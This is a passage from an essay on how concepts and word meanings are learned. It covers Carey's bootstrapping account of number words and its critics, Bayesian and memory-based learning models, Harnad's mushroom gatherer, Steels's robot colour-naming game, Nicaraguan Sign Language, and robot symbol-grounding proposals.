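Carey's next example is harder to dismiss. She argues that people have a mechanism for learning kinds of objects. When someone meets an unfamiliar object whose structure looks too regular or too useful to be an accident, the mechanism creates a new concept, which Carey glosses as being the same kind of thing as that object. A traveller who sees her first kangaroo stores its appearance and assumes that something causes its structure and that other members of the kind share that cause. She treats everything else as open to revision, including whether it is a new kind at all, since it might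 be a mutant raccoon.

This helps with the problem of pointing. The mechanism produces the concept "kangaroo" rather than "undetached kangaroo parts", although people can think about the latter, as philosophers do. A child with this mechanism would take "chanterelle" to name a kind of mushroom without needing her grandmother to rule out the other possible meanings. Other kinds of learners can have such tendencies too, and a language model already trained on a vast amount of text brings many of them.

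The kangaroo case is closer to Fodor's triggering than Carey allows, because a single encounter is enough and the learner already has the general idea of a kind of object. But Carey can answer the doorknob puzzle by saying that the concept is about kangaroos because the mechanism formed it from an encounter with a kangaroo.

### How children find out what "seven" means

Carey thinks other concepts are much harder to learn, because nothing in the learner is ready to receive them. She has studied one such case in detail, the meanings of number words.

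According to Carey, infants have two systems that deal with number. One tracks individual objects with a separate mental symbol for each, up to three. The other estimates the size of larger collections, too roughly to tell ten from eleven. Toddlers soon also learn words and endings that mark quantity, such as "a", "some" and the plural, but neither these nor the two earlier systems can represent exactly seven.

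Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children learn to recite the number words and to touch things one at a time as they recite. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. They then learn what "one" means and treat the other number words as meaning something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three", and sometimes "four". A child who has reached "two" can hand over two crayons, but if you ask her for five she grabs a handful, even though she can recite well past five. Different tasks place a child at the same stage.

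Then, at around three and a half, she works out how counting gives the number of things, which settles the meanings of all the words on her list at once. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after a metaphor of Quine's. The list starts as a placeholder, a series of words whose only meaning is their order. Separately, the child has learned that "one", "two" and "three" go with sets of those sizes. When she counts three crayons, she ends on the word "three", which is also her word for a set of that size. This coincidence leads her to match the order of the words to the order of the set sizes, so that one step along the list goes with one more crayon. She extends the pattern to the rest of the list, and "seven" comes to mean one more than "six".

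In Carey's view, the child has acquired a new primitive concept, because the meaning of "seven" comes partly from its place in the counting list and not from any definition in terms she had as a baby. She can then reason about quantities that she can't tell apart by looking. *Is nativism sufficient in the acquisition of number word meanings?* notes that numerate children as young as five can do this with large exact numbers.

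Studies of people who have no count list give some support to this account. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã in the Amazon and of people who communicate by home-made signs, and neither group shows evidence of exact numbers beyond the small ones. The Pirahã can still match one large set to another item by item, so they can get the number right even though they lack a way to represent it.

A parent teaches a child a sequence of words long before the child can attach any meaning to them. A parent who could recite the words but not use them could also teach this sequence.

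Carey and Irene Pepperberg tested something similar with Alex, an African grey parrot that Pepperberg had trained for decades. Alex learned to say how many things he saw, first for sets of three and four, then two and five, then one and six. He also learned to name the written numerals 1 to 6. Over about a year, he learned to name the numerals 7 and 8, with no hint that they stood for numbers. Finally, his trainers taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8, which took a few hours.

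Nobody had ever shown him seven things and called them seven. The first time an experimenter asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. With eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When asked which colour of block there were seven or eight of, he was right eleven times out of twelve.

Alex was one bird with an unusual education, and Carey admits that Alex's inference about 7 was wildly unwarranted, since nothing he had been told ruled out 7 meaning twenty. But the numbers he already knew went up by one. His trainers knew what seven was, but the lessons on 7 and 8 did not use that knowledge, so a trainer who knew only the order of the numerals could have given the same lessons.

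### Numbers that start over at ten

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, dispute the step from "three" to the rest of the counting list. The child is supposed to infer that each number word stands for sets with one more object than the word before. To infer this, she must already be able to think of "one more than n" for any n, which is most of what she was meant to be learning. Otherwise she could just as well conclude that the numbers start over after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two, since this also fits everything she knows about "one", "two" and "three".

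Rips (2008) illustrates the objection with twins, Jan and Fran. Both can recite up to "nine", know what the first three words mean, and draw the inference that Carey describes. One could still go on to learn the ordinary numbers while the other learns numbers that loop. At least one real child seems to have believed that numbers loop. He told an interviewer that the numbers go up to a million and ninety-nine and then start again from zero. When she suggested a million one hundred, he said he wished there was one.

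Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, agrees with much of this. She says that simple counting is the first scheme that represents even a finite part of the natural numbers, and she adds in a later article that a child with a list of ten words does not yet have a general idea of an integer. Children discover later that there is no highest number. So the objection succeeds against the claim that learning to count gives a child the infinite series. It is much weaker against the claim that the child has learned "seven", because she hears adults use "seven" for sets of seven and not for a single crayon.

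*From numerical concepts to concepts of number* (Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth, 2008), by the same group, also questions whether infants' abilities with quantity lead to arithmetic at all. The dispute over looping numbers has continued. *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021) argues that Jacob Beck, who had defended Carey, dismissed the problem of deviant interpretations too easily, and offers a solution to a stronger version of it.

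Rey (2014) objects more generally in *Innate and Learned* that a child can't use an analogy unless she understands it, and that bootstrapping confirms hypotheses she must already be able to express. If she couldn't express them, nothing would select the right one from the infinitely many that fit her evidence. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates the problem. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We all expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, but the evidence is equally consistent with their being blue.

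Carey replies that everyone has to explain why people prefer some generalizations to others. Her own explanation is that the child compares only a short list and a few small sets, whose structure limits what the child can conclude. The child can notice that three is one more than two by comparing small sets, which infants' tracking system allows, without needing the general rule for producing the next number. This answers the charge of circularity well, though it doesn't show that the child's conclusion is justified, which Carey never claimed.

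Carey also accepts that she could be wrong about what infants start with. In *Number Nativism*, Clarke (2025) argues that the case against innate representations of precise natural numbers is weaker than most people think. He takes the best argument against them as a challenge to produce positive evidence. He offers some from psycholinguistic work on the Tolerance Principle, a proposed formula for how many exceptions a grammatical rule can have before children stop treating it as general. If he is right, bootstrapping has much less to explain.

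### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model to show that bootstrapping need not be circular. The model receives sets of objects, each paired with a number word, and has to find a rule that returns the right word for any set.

The model starts with fifteen basic operations. Three of them test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members. Others combine sets, pick out a member or remove one. The model also has logical operations such as "if" and "not". It can move forwards and backwards along the list of number words and check whether two words are the same. It can also use recursion, in which a rule can call itself. It has no operation that takes a number to the next number, and none for number systems that loop back to the start.

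Every legal combination of these operations is a possible rule. The counting rule, roughly, returns "one" if the set has one member. Otherwise it removes a member, applies itself to the rest, and returns the word after that result on the list. Given three crayons, it removes one and then another, gets "one" for the last crayon, and then moves two words along the list to "three".

The model scores each rule by Bayes' theorem:

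P(rule | data) ∝ P(rule) × P(data | rule)

The first factor is higher for shorter rules and carries an extra penalty for recursion. The second measures how well a rule predicts the words. In the main simulation, with ten number words, a rule gets 0.775 for each word it predicts correctly, 0.025 for each one it gets wrong, and 0.1 when it makes no prediction. So a rule does better by leaving "six" undefined than by guessing.

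Piantadosi and colleagues gave the model number words at the frequencies found in adults' speech to young children, in which "one" is far more common than "two", and so on. With little data, the best rule defined only "one". With more, it also defined "two", and then "three", until the best rule was the counting rule, which covers the whole list. Children learn in the same order. Looping rules scored worse because they are longer and predict the wrong words for large sets. When the researchers labelled the sets so that the words started over after "five", the same model learned the looping system instead.

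This answers Rips's charge of circularity fairly well. The ordinary numbers are no more built in than looping ones, and the model learns whichever its data support. But the result depends on which operations the researchers gave the model. They say that a ready-made operation for looping numbers would substantially change the predictions. The timing of the final leap depends on the penalty for recursion, which they set by hand. Without a penalty, the leap comes too early, soon after "one". They also assume that the list of number words never loops back, so the boy who stopped at a million and ninety-nine could still raise his objection.

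Carey denies that children learn number words this way. She argues that children have no explicit symbol for "exactly two" to start with, and that in the model knowing "one" plays no part in learning the later words. She also finds it unrealistic that a child would consider more than 11,000 rules, and asks how a child would know to use only these fifteen operations out of everything in the child's head. Her question about the operations is harder to answer than her complaint about the number of rules, which is partly unfair because Piantadosi and colleagues present the model as an account of what an ideal learner would conclude, not of how children search.

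The two accounts also differ about what a teacher could do. In the model, a child who heard only about sets of one, two and three would never learn the general principle, because simpler rules already explain everything she hears. On Carey's account, more practice with those small sets might be what she needs to notice the pattern. Das, Cheyette and colleagues report in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, a 2026 draft, that experiments support Carey's account. Extra counting of small sets helps children learn the general principle sooner. So parents may be able to help a child learn what "seven" means without showing her seven of anything.

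### Concepts that a learner could have

Part of the disagreement with Fodor is about what it takes to have a concept. Suppose a gatherer can see whether a mushroom has white gills, a ring and a cup, and can combine these features with "and", "or" and "not". Three yes-or-no features make eight types of mushroom, and there are 256 ways to divide eight types into poisonous and safe. She can express all 256 before her first lesson, but she may never have thought of most of them, and she doesn't know which one correctly separates the poisonous mushrooms from the safe ones.

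The 256 divisions are the learner's space of possible concepts. She possesses only those she can now use to sort and reason. Rey uses "possess" more broadly, to cover any concept a person has the potential to use, so that learning only makes the concept manifest. Carey replies that in this sense everyone would have to agree that babies possess the concept of a quark, since some of them grow up to use it. The bunting illustrates the difference between possible concepts and possessed ones. It could learn any of a huge number of star patterns as north, but none of them is stored in its head before it looks at the sky.

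The distinction answers Fodor on the point that matters most to a teacher. Even if a learner can express every candidate in advance, she still has to learn from someone or something which one is right. Eight correct labels, one for each type of mushroom, would pick out one of the 256 divisions, and either the clerk or the grandmother could supply them. The labels would let the girl sort mushrooms she could not sort before. Fodor's later claim about complex concepts is, in effect, that she has to put a combination together before she can test it. That is true, but she may put it together only because of the lesson.

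Fodor's main point still holds despite this distinction. A learner that can only combine what it started with is limited to what those combinations can express. If the poisonous mushrooms differ from the safe ones only in smell, none of the 256 divisions is right, and no number of labels will help her until she can use smell.

There are two conflicting ways around this. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that new concepts are combinations of existing ones, but hold that words like "bureaucrat" have underlying structure. They think a rich enough inner language could build such concepts from a small stock of primitives. So far they have done this for number words but not for words like "bureaucrat", and the approach depends heavily on choosing the right primitives. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman acknowledge in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016) that modellers typically just assume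 them. Carey agrees with Fodor that most such concepts are primitive, but argues that people can acquire new primitives. The bunting shows that something like this happens in animals. Whether it also happens when children learn "seven" depends on what logical abilities small children have, and Carey says that nobody yet knows.

Das and colleagues try to support Carey's side with a working model. They object that earlier programs built in the primitives that Fodor said a learner would need. In their version, the child starts with the two infant systems and an ordered list of words with almost no meaning. Storing the list and the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" separately takes up memory, and the model saves space once it matches each step along the list to the addition of one object. It then turns the words themselves into a new system of quantities, in which "five" is one more than "four".

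The model also covers facts the earlier one left out. Many children who can hand over the right number of objects can't say whether six or nine is more, so the leap at three and a half is less sudden than it looked. Children who speak Slovenian, which has a grammatical form for pairs, learn "two" early.

Even so, this version searches only 75 candidate systems for the natural numbers, including the correct one, and it assumes a general ability to define things recursively. Fodor could say that the researchers have moved the built-in part somewhere else. They reply that this ability is not specific to number, and that it is hard to use until something in the child's surroundings suggests how. For number, the count list does this, and she learns it from other people.

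## Learning categories from consequences and from peers

Children get their list of number words from people who can already count, but somebody must once have learned to count without such help. The same goes for every other category that people teach. When no teacher has a category, a learner can acquire it by acting on a guess and seeing what happens, or several learners who all lack it can work one out together.

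### Learning by getting sick

Harnad imagines a world that contains nothing but mushrooms, where people live by finding and eating them. One kind is edible and the other is poisonous, and they look very much alike. He stipulates that a small taste of the poisonous kind makes a person only a little sick, so people can survive a mistake and learn from it.

A newcomer can't tell the two kinds apart. She eats what she finds, and after getting sick a few times she starts calling some of them "toadstools" and leaving them alone. From then on, her neural networks give each mushroom one of the two names, and she eats it or refuses it accordingly. If she eats it and gets sick, the name was wrong, and the networks become less likely to give that name to similar mushrooms. Eventually they find features that keep her fed and well. If she picks all the mushrooms in her part of the woods and moves on,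 those features may not work in the new place, and she would then have to find new ones.

Harnad calls these networks "supervised", but in his example the corrections come from the gatherer's own body, not from a supervisor. Slugs eat death caps without harm, so no single class of poisonous things holds for every animal. A mushroom is poisonous to her because of what it does to her liver, which doesn't need any categories to react to it.

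However, the gatherer learns less from consequences than she would from a grandmother. If she refuses a mushroom, she goes hungry whether it was poisonous or not. Suppose that white-gilled mushrooms make her sick twice and she stops eating them. If some white-gilled kinds in her woods are edible, she'll never find out by herself. This is why Harnad's example includes a friend, who eats what she refused and does well on it. The friend doesn't need to have the category either, since he may just be hungrier or more reckless.

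She also has to work out what to blame. A death cap usually takes more than six hours to make anyone ill, and by then a diner may have eaten several other things. Even if she suspects the right mushroom, she still has to work out whether its colour, smell, shape or the place where it grew signals the danger. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, calls this the problem of "credit/blame" assignment, a term from machine learning.

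Animals have some built-in help with it. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they drank. Rats that the experimenters then made ill avoided the flavour afterwards, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and the click. So the rats, too, brought something to the lesson, in their case some idea of what sort of thing causes sickness. That only narrowed the possible causes, and they still had to learn which flavour to avoid.

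Harnad's example therefore answers the origin question for at least some categories. The first person who could tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones could have learned to do so without a teacher, by eating mushrooms and getting sick from the poisonous ones.

### What an inner state is for

Harnad thinks psychology only has to explain how people sort things, and he leaves aside what their inner states are really about. Philosophers who take up that question have used the same kind of history to answer it.

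Dretske had earlier proposed that the learning period fixes what a state is about. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) relies instead on what learning recruits the state to do. Suppose a state in the gatherer's brain occurs whenever she sees white gills, a ring and a cup together. At first it has no effect on what she does. But in her woods this state goes with poison, so refusing a mushroom whenever it occurs keeps her well, and learning strengthens the link between the state and the refusal. Because the state indicated poison, it now makes her refuse mushrooms. Dretske concludes that it has acquired the function of indicating poison, and so represents poison.

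Dretske explains error as a failure of function. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" misrepresents the tank because its function is to show how much fuel there is. The gatherer's state fails in the same way if it occurs when she sees a harmless lookalike. But people gave the gauge its function, whereas the state acquired its function through the gatherer's own history of meals.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains a signal's meaning by looking at whatever uses the signal. A startled beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, and those occasions explain why beavers still respond to slaps. So on Millikan's view the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

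This deals well with Christiansen and Chater's example of the person who mistakes shadows for people at night. Millikan can reply that only the occasions that explain why the person has such a state at all matter, however often shadows trigger it. People were presumably present on those occasions.

A standard objection is that a history of success doesn't determine exactly what a state is about. Frogs snap at small dark things that move, and in a pond nearly all of these are flies. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. The question is whether it has mistaken the pellet for food or correctly detected a small dark moving thing. Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle this, because every snap that caught a fly also caught a small dark moving thing. Millikan answers that the state is about food, since only food did the frogs any good. Karen Neander also explains content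 by function, but she says the state is about small dark moving things, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to when it is working properly.

The gatherer is an easier case because she can learn. If she moves to woods where white gills no longer go with poison, she will get sick or go hungry, and then change the features she relies on. A frog in a pond full of pellets would just go on snapping. That the gatherer changes features to keep tracking poison is a good reason to say that her state is about poison and not about gills. Dretske had suggested something like this in 1986. Some uncertainty remains, since nothing in her history separates "poisonous" from "bad for me to eat".

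The uncertainty is greater when a person gives the reward. A girl whose grandmother praises her for refusing death caps may develop a state whose function is to detect poison, or one whose function is to detect what her grandmother disapproves of, and these differ whenever her grandmother is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous.

### How the colour guessing game works

Nobody gets sick from drawing the line between blue and green in the wrong place, so consequences of the kind Harnad describes can't explain why people who talk to each other draw it in roughly the same place. Steels proposed that they come to agree by talking. He describes a version with humanoid robots that walk up to a table of colour samples. The robots start with no colour categories or words, and nobody tells them which colours they will see.

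Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), give the rules in full. Two agents play each round, one as speaker and the other as hearer:

1. Both agents see the same few colour samples, called the context. The speaker picks one of them as the topic and doesn't reveal which.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. If it has none, the round fails, and the speaker creates a category around the topic or stretches an old one to cover it.
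3. The speaker says the word that it associates most strongly with this category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer finds the category that it associates most strongly with the word, and points to the sample that fits this category best.
5. If the hearer has pointed to the topic, the round succeeds. If it has pointed to something else or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic. The hearer then looks for a category of its own that singles out the topic, or creates one, and links the word to it.
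6. Both agents update their scores.

Every link between a word and a category has a strength between 0 and 1, and a new link starts at 0.5. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the link they used. The speaker also subtracts 0.1 from the word's links to other categories, and the hearer subtracts 0.1 from the category's links to other words. After a failure, both subtract 0.1 from the link they used. Suppose a hearer links its reddish category to "wabado" at 0.6 and to "bolima" at 0.5. Two successful rounds with "bolima" change the strengths to 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent will say "bolima" the next time it has to name something reddish. Words that succeed are used more and so succeed more often, until the agents settle on one word for the category.

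The categories change too. Each one is a small network of units, and each unit responds most strongly to one particular colour:

z_j(x) = exp(−½ Σ_i ((x_i − m_ji)/σ)²)

y(x) = Σ_j w_j z_j(x)

Here x is a sample described by three numbers: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between yellow and blue. Unit j responds most to the colour m_j, and σ sets how quickly the response falls off for other colours. The network adds up the responses z_j, weighted by w_j, and the agent assigns the sample to the category with the highest total y. When a category leads to successful communication, its weights go up. All weights decay slowly, so an agent gradually loses the categories it doesn't use.

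In this way, talking affects the categories themselves and not only their names. An agent can lose a category because it never helps agents understand each other, even if it works perfectly well for telling samples apart.

### What the agents agreed on

Steels and Belpaeme simulated populations of ten agents. Each round involved four of 1,269 Munsell chips, the standard colour chips that anthropologists use. In the first simulations, agents learned alone by distinguishing the topic chip from the other three, without communicating. After 1,000 rounds they succeeded nearly every time, but each divided up the colours differently. Other agents played the full guessing game, and after 10,000 rounds the hearer pointed to the right chip about 90% of the time.

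Steels and Belpaeme measured how similar the agents' categories were by the average distance between two agents' category sets, which is zero if the sets are identical. They compared agents within each of five populations and between populations. They also tried a third method, in which agents inherited their categories. The half of the agents that did best at telling chips apart survived and left slightly mutated copies.

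| How agents got their categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Guessing game | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |
| Simulated evolution | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |

Agents that talked to each other developed nearly the same categories, while the categories of agents that didn't talk remained far less alike. Simulated evolution worked as well as talking but took many generations. No method gave different populations the same categories, even though all the agents had identical eyes and drew on the same chips.

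The chips in these runs covered the colour space fairly evenly, unlike the colours in real scenes. If colours in nature fall into clusters, agents might find the same clusters without communicating. Steels and Belpaeme tested this with 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of towns. The agents' categories became more alike but stayed well short of identical. Categories from the nature photographs correlated only slightly better with human colour categories (0.615) than those from random colours did (0.562).

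This is a counterexample to the regress argument's account of teaching. In each round, the speaker uses a category to pick out the topic, but the hearer receives only a word and a pointing gesture, and uses a category of its own. No agent starts with the categories that the population ends up sharing. Once those categories exist, newcomers can learn them in the ordinary way. Communication held up when beginners kept replacing existing agents, as long as the replacement wasn't too fast.

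Pointing is much less ambiguous in this setting than in the cases Augustine and Quine described. The chips differ only in colour, so the hearer can't take "wabado" to mean a shape or a way of walking. Some ambiguity remains, though. If the brightest sample is usually also the yellow one, some agents may take a word to mean "bright" and others "yellow", and they'll understand each other well enough until they meet a sample that is bright and blue.

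Agreement is also the only thing the game rewards. If every agent in a population called death caps "edible", they would communicate perfectly, but eating the mushrooms would poison them. Peers can settle a category by themselves only where agreeing on a boundary matters more than where the boundary lies.

### From naming to language

Harnad thinks that Steels and Belpaeme have the right components but combine them in the wrong way. Their agents only have to tell a chip from the three others on the table, which he calls discrimination, not identification. He adds that people acquire categories by suffering the consequences of getting them wrong, whereas here a wrong guess has consequences only because the experimenters say so. Colour is also an odd choice of example, because it varies along only a few dimensions and people are born with eyes that do much of the sorting for them.

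He also denies that the agents have a language. When two people are looking at the same objects, one can point to show the other which object she has in mind. He thinks language added descriptions, such as "a horse with stripes". Very few people can describe red, though most can describe a chair in many ways.

Harnad is right about language, since Steels and Belpaeme's agents never combine two words. His complaint about the consequences of mistakes is weaker than it looks. He grants that for some categories culture partly determines what counts as a mistake, and colour words seem to be like this, because many languages have one word for both blue and green. A child who uses such a word wrongly gets a puzzled look or the wrong crayon, which is no worse than what happens to the agents.

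In one human case, learners did develop combinations without a language teacher. Until the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and communicated with gestures they had worked out with their hearing families. In 1977 a school in Managua began to bring deaf children together in large numbers. The teachers taught in Spanish and knew no sign language. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus, and developed a shared way of signing. Each year younger children arrived, learned it from the older ones and changed it. The result is now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

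Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied one of these changes in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They compared three groups of ten deaf signers, who had joined the community before 1984, between 1984 and 1993, or later. All of them had started signing by about age six. Ten hearing Spanish speakers also took part so that the researchers could study the gestures they made while talking. Everyone watched a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep street, and then told the story to someone else.

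The researchers looked at how people's hands showed the manner of the movement (rolling) and its path (downward). The hearing speakers put both into a single gesture that looked like the event, circling a hand as it moved down. The earliest signers mostly did the same. Signers from the two later groups mostly made one sign for rolling and then another for going down.

Separate signs for rolling and descending depict the event less accurately, since the cat did both at once. But they let a signer use "roll" for something that rolls uphill, or say that something went down without rolling. Signers also showed that the two movements happened together by repeating the manner sign, as in "roll, descend, roll". The researchers did not find this pattern in the hearing speakers' gestures.

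The younger children learned from signers who mostly expressed manner and path together, but they developed a system that expressed them separately. Their hearing teachers couldn't have supplied this system. The children may already have had the categories, since anybody who has watched a ball can tell rolling from falling, but they gained a shared way of dividing up an event to talk about it. The groups were small, and the researchers inferred the language's history by comparing people who had learned it at different times.

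A later study comes closer to showing the effect on concepts. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group often failed to predict what somebody with a false belief would do, while younger signers did better. When the adults were retested two years later, they had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their predictions had improved. The signs may have given them a new concept, or may only have made it easier to use one they already had.

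### Whether the designer has already supplied the meaning

Steels claims that his experiments solve the symbol grounding problem, because no human supplies the symbols or their meanings. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller asks in response who the robots' success is a success for. The programmers set communication as the aim and chose the settings that achieve it.

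Taddeo and Floridi had already made the same objection to robots that learn from rewards. Their target was CLARION, a system by Ron Sun that learns partly by Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each action is in each situation. After every action, it corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, and r is the reward that follows. The next term is the value of the best action available in the new situation s′, discounted by γ because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

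Suppose a robot forager uses this rule, and no meal affects later ones, so the future term drops out. A meal that drains its battery has a reward of −10, refusing a mushroom has a reward of 0, and α is 0.5. The robot's estimate for eating a mushroom with white gills, a ring and a cup starts at 0. One battery-draining meal lowers the estimate to −5 and a second lowers it to −7.5, both below the value of 0 for refusing.

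Taddeo and Floridi say that such a system gets its meanings from outside, because the programmer determines the tasks, rewards and punishments. Sun also suggested that the agents' capacities could evolve. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer is a *deus ex machina* in artificial evolution, because the programmer chooses the environment and the fitness formula, which scores the agents and so determines which of them reproduce.

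The forager's programmer decided that losing charge is bad, and she had to be able to measure it. If she had reversed the signs, the same robot would have learned to seek out death caps, and that would have counted as success. But her program doesn't mention gills, and she may be unable to tell one mushroom from another. She could choose the robot's goal with only a category of outcomes, without having the category of mushrooms that the robot learned.

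Some rewards do supply the category. If the programmer inspected every mushroom and pressed a button when the robot refused a poisonous one, her reward would be a label in another form. A fitness formula that gave points for avoiding white gills would also supply the category. One way to check is to ask whether she could have sorted the mushrooms herself before the robot learned to.

Taddeo and Floridi mention Go as a game too complex for Q-learning. In 2017, the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by a different method but from an equally bare reward. It had the rules, played against itself and found out who had won each game. Within three days it was strong enough to win all hundred games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Any beginner can learn to score a finished game. The designers could not have said which unfinished positions were winning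 as well as the program could, so they didn't give it that category. (A proof checker can correct an AI system in a similar way without being able to find a proof.)

The guessing game passes the same check. Its designers wrote the script, including when to point and how much to change the scores, but five populations following that script developed five different sets of colour categories. The script can't have contained all five sets, and there is no reason to think it contained any of them.

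Müller's question about success remains unanswered. The gatherer minds being sick, but a robot with a falling number in its memory may not mind anything. Müller cites Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues for the view that robots like Steels's have no life to lose and so lack the right kind of organisation. If that's correct, the robot's goals may not be its own. But the same would be true if its designer knew everything about mushrooms, so this has no bearing on what a teacher must know.

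### A robot that names its own movements

Taddeo and Floridi tried to avoid goals altogether in their own 2007 solution. They imagine a robot called FOTOC that moves around a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides. Whenever it does something, such as turning left, it enters an internal state. They propose this state as the first meaning of the robot's symbol, whatever the action was for.

FOTOC consists of two machines. The first interacts with the laboratory, and each kind of action or perception puts it into a particular state. The second has no contact with the laboratory and reads only the first machine's states. When it receives a new state, it takes an unused symbol from a stock and stores the two as a pair. When it receives the same state again, it produces the same symbol. The first machine therefore turns an interaction e into a state f(e), and the second turns that state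 into a symbol g(f(e)).

General symbols come from poor resolution. The first machine may be in the same state after a turn of 15 degrees as after one of 30. The second machine reads these states even more coarsely and may not distinguish left turns from right turns. It then has a single symbol for both, which an observer could translate as "turning", even though nobody told FOTOC to group them.

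The robots still have to learn to pair the same symbol with the same state every time. Taddeo and Floridi rely on Hebb's rule, roughly that connections grow stronger when the things they connect are active together. To explain where the rule comes from, they suppose that in some parts of their simulated population's environment, the energy the agents live on favours those that follow the rule.

This is surprising, given their objection to Sun. Somebody still has to put the energy there, and a population of Sun's agents could adapt to its surroundings in the same way. If placing the energy supplies no meaning, it's hard to see why a fitness formula must supply any.

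The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka argues that Taddeo and Floridi's solution fails their own test, the zero semantic commitment condition. She also finds the relation between symbols and internal states much too loose and the theory's notion of action defective. Her most damaging criticism is that the symbols can't misrepresent anything, which makes them useless to the robot and leaves it unclear why they need grounding. She still considers the proposal one of the best-developed attempts at the problem.

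FOTOC illustrates her point about misrepresentation. Its symbol for turning occurs whenever the second machine reads a turning state. Taddeo and Floridi say that the state still provides the meaning even if the robot acts at random or incorrectly. So if FOTOC turns left when it should have gone straight, it has correctly named a left turn. Unless it broke down, nothing it did could make the symbol wrong.

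Errors do appear later in Taddeo and Floridi's paper, when the agents start to communicate. Taddeo and Floridi borrow a guessing game from Steels and place the agents among three kinds of predators. One agent produces a symbol, and another responds by opening its mouth to feed or by hiding. An agent that opens its mouth when it should have hidden is less likely to survive, and those that survive learn to link the symbol to the right response.

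They insist that this comes after grounding, since each robot already has its own symbols before it meets another. But a robot's symbols are no use to it, and can't be wrong, until it has met another robot and a mistake can get it eaten. From then on, it learns much as Harnad's gatherer does.

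## Learning a category from a description

Harnad's gatherer learns which mushrooms are safe to eat by trial and error, and her mistakes leave her sick or hungry. Her neighbour can avoid those mistakes if she tells him to leave alone any mushroom with white gills, a ring and a cup. Teaching him by example could take eight labelled mushrooms, one for each combination of these features, but he can learn from her description without seeing any, provided he already knows what gills, rings and cups are.

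### What a listener needs to learn "zebra"

Harnad writes the description of a zebra as a small equation:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

A girl who has learned to recognize horses and stripes by seeing them could, in principle, recognize the first zebra she meets from the description "a horse with stripes." "Horse" and "stripes" are grounded for her because she can find the things they name, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from them. She can then use "zebra" to describe something else, which grounds the word for that thing in the same way.

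The listener must therefore already have the categories that the description mentions. She must also know how to combine them, and the "&" doesn't fully specify how. A horse under a striped blanket includes both a horse and stripes, but she won't call it a zebra if she understands that the stripes have to be on the animal's coat.

The speaker needs much less. Suppose the girl hears the description from a man who has been blind from birth. He couldn't point out a zebra, a horse or a stripe across a field. But as long as he repeats the words correctly, even without believing them, she can use them as well as if a zookeeper had said them. The regress argument's premise that a teacher must have a category to pass it on is false for descriptions.

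If she sees an okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs and hindquarters, and asks whether it is a zebra, a zookeeper could look and tell her, but the blind man can't. The mistake is easy to make. In 1901 the zoologist Philip Sclater, working only from strips of okapi hide, classified the animal as a kind of horse. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that definitions are exact only in mathematics and logic, so a listener may need further experience, or somebody who has the category, to correct what she took from the description.

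The man's description probably originated with someone who had seen a zebra, but people can also describe things nobody has seen. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, quote J. K. Rowling's account of the Clabbert, a fictional tree-dwelling cross between a monkey and a frog, with mottled green skin, webbed hands and short horns. A reader who met a Clabbert would probably recognize it. A new category can thus be formed by combining old ones, without anyone having learned it from examples, though the old ones still have to come from somewhere.

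### Foragers that learn by hearsay

Cangelosi and Harnad studied how much learners gain by getting a category from others. They call learning by trial and error "sensorimotor toil" and learning from hearsay "symbolic theft", although whoever shares the category loses nothing. Their simulated foragers live on a 20 by 20 grid with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat any mushroom with black spots on its cap. If the stalk is dark, it should mark the place, because these mushrooms give off a painful toxin that digging in the earth blocks. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark the place and come back later, since more of the same kind will grow there. Ten of the mushrooms have both features, ten only the spots, ten only the dark stalk and ten neither. Three other features vary but don't affect what the forager should do.

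Each forager is a small neural network. Its input units receive the direction of the nearest mushroom (one unit), the mushroom's features (five) and any calls from another forager (three). The input units feed five hidden units, which feed eight output units. Two of the outputs control movement, three control eating, marking and returning, and three produce the calls EAT, MARK and RETURN. After each action, the program compares the forager's action and call with the correct ones and adjusts the connections to reduce the error.

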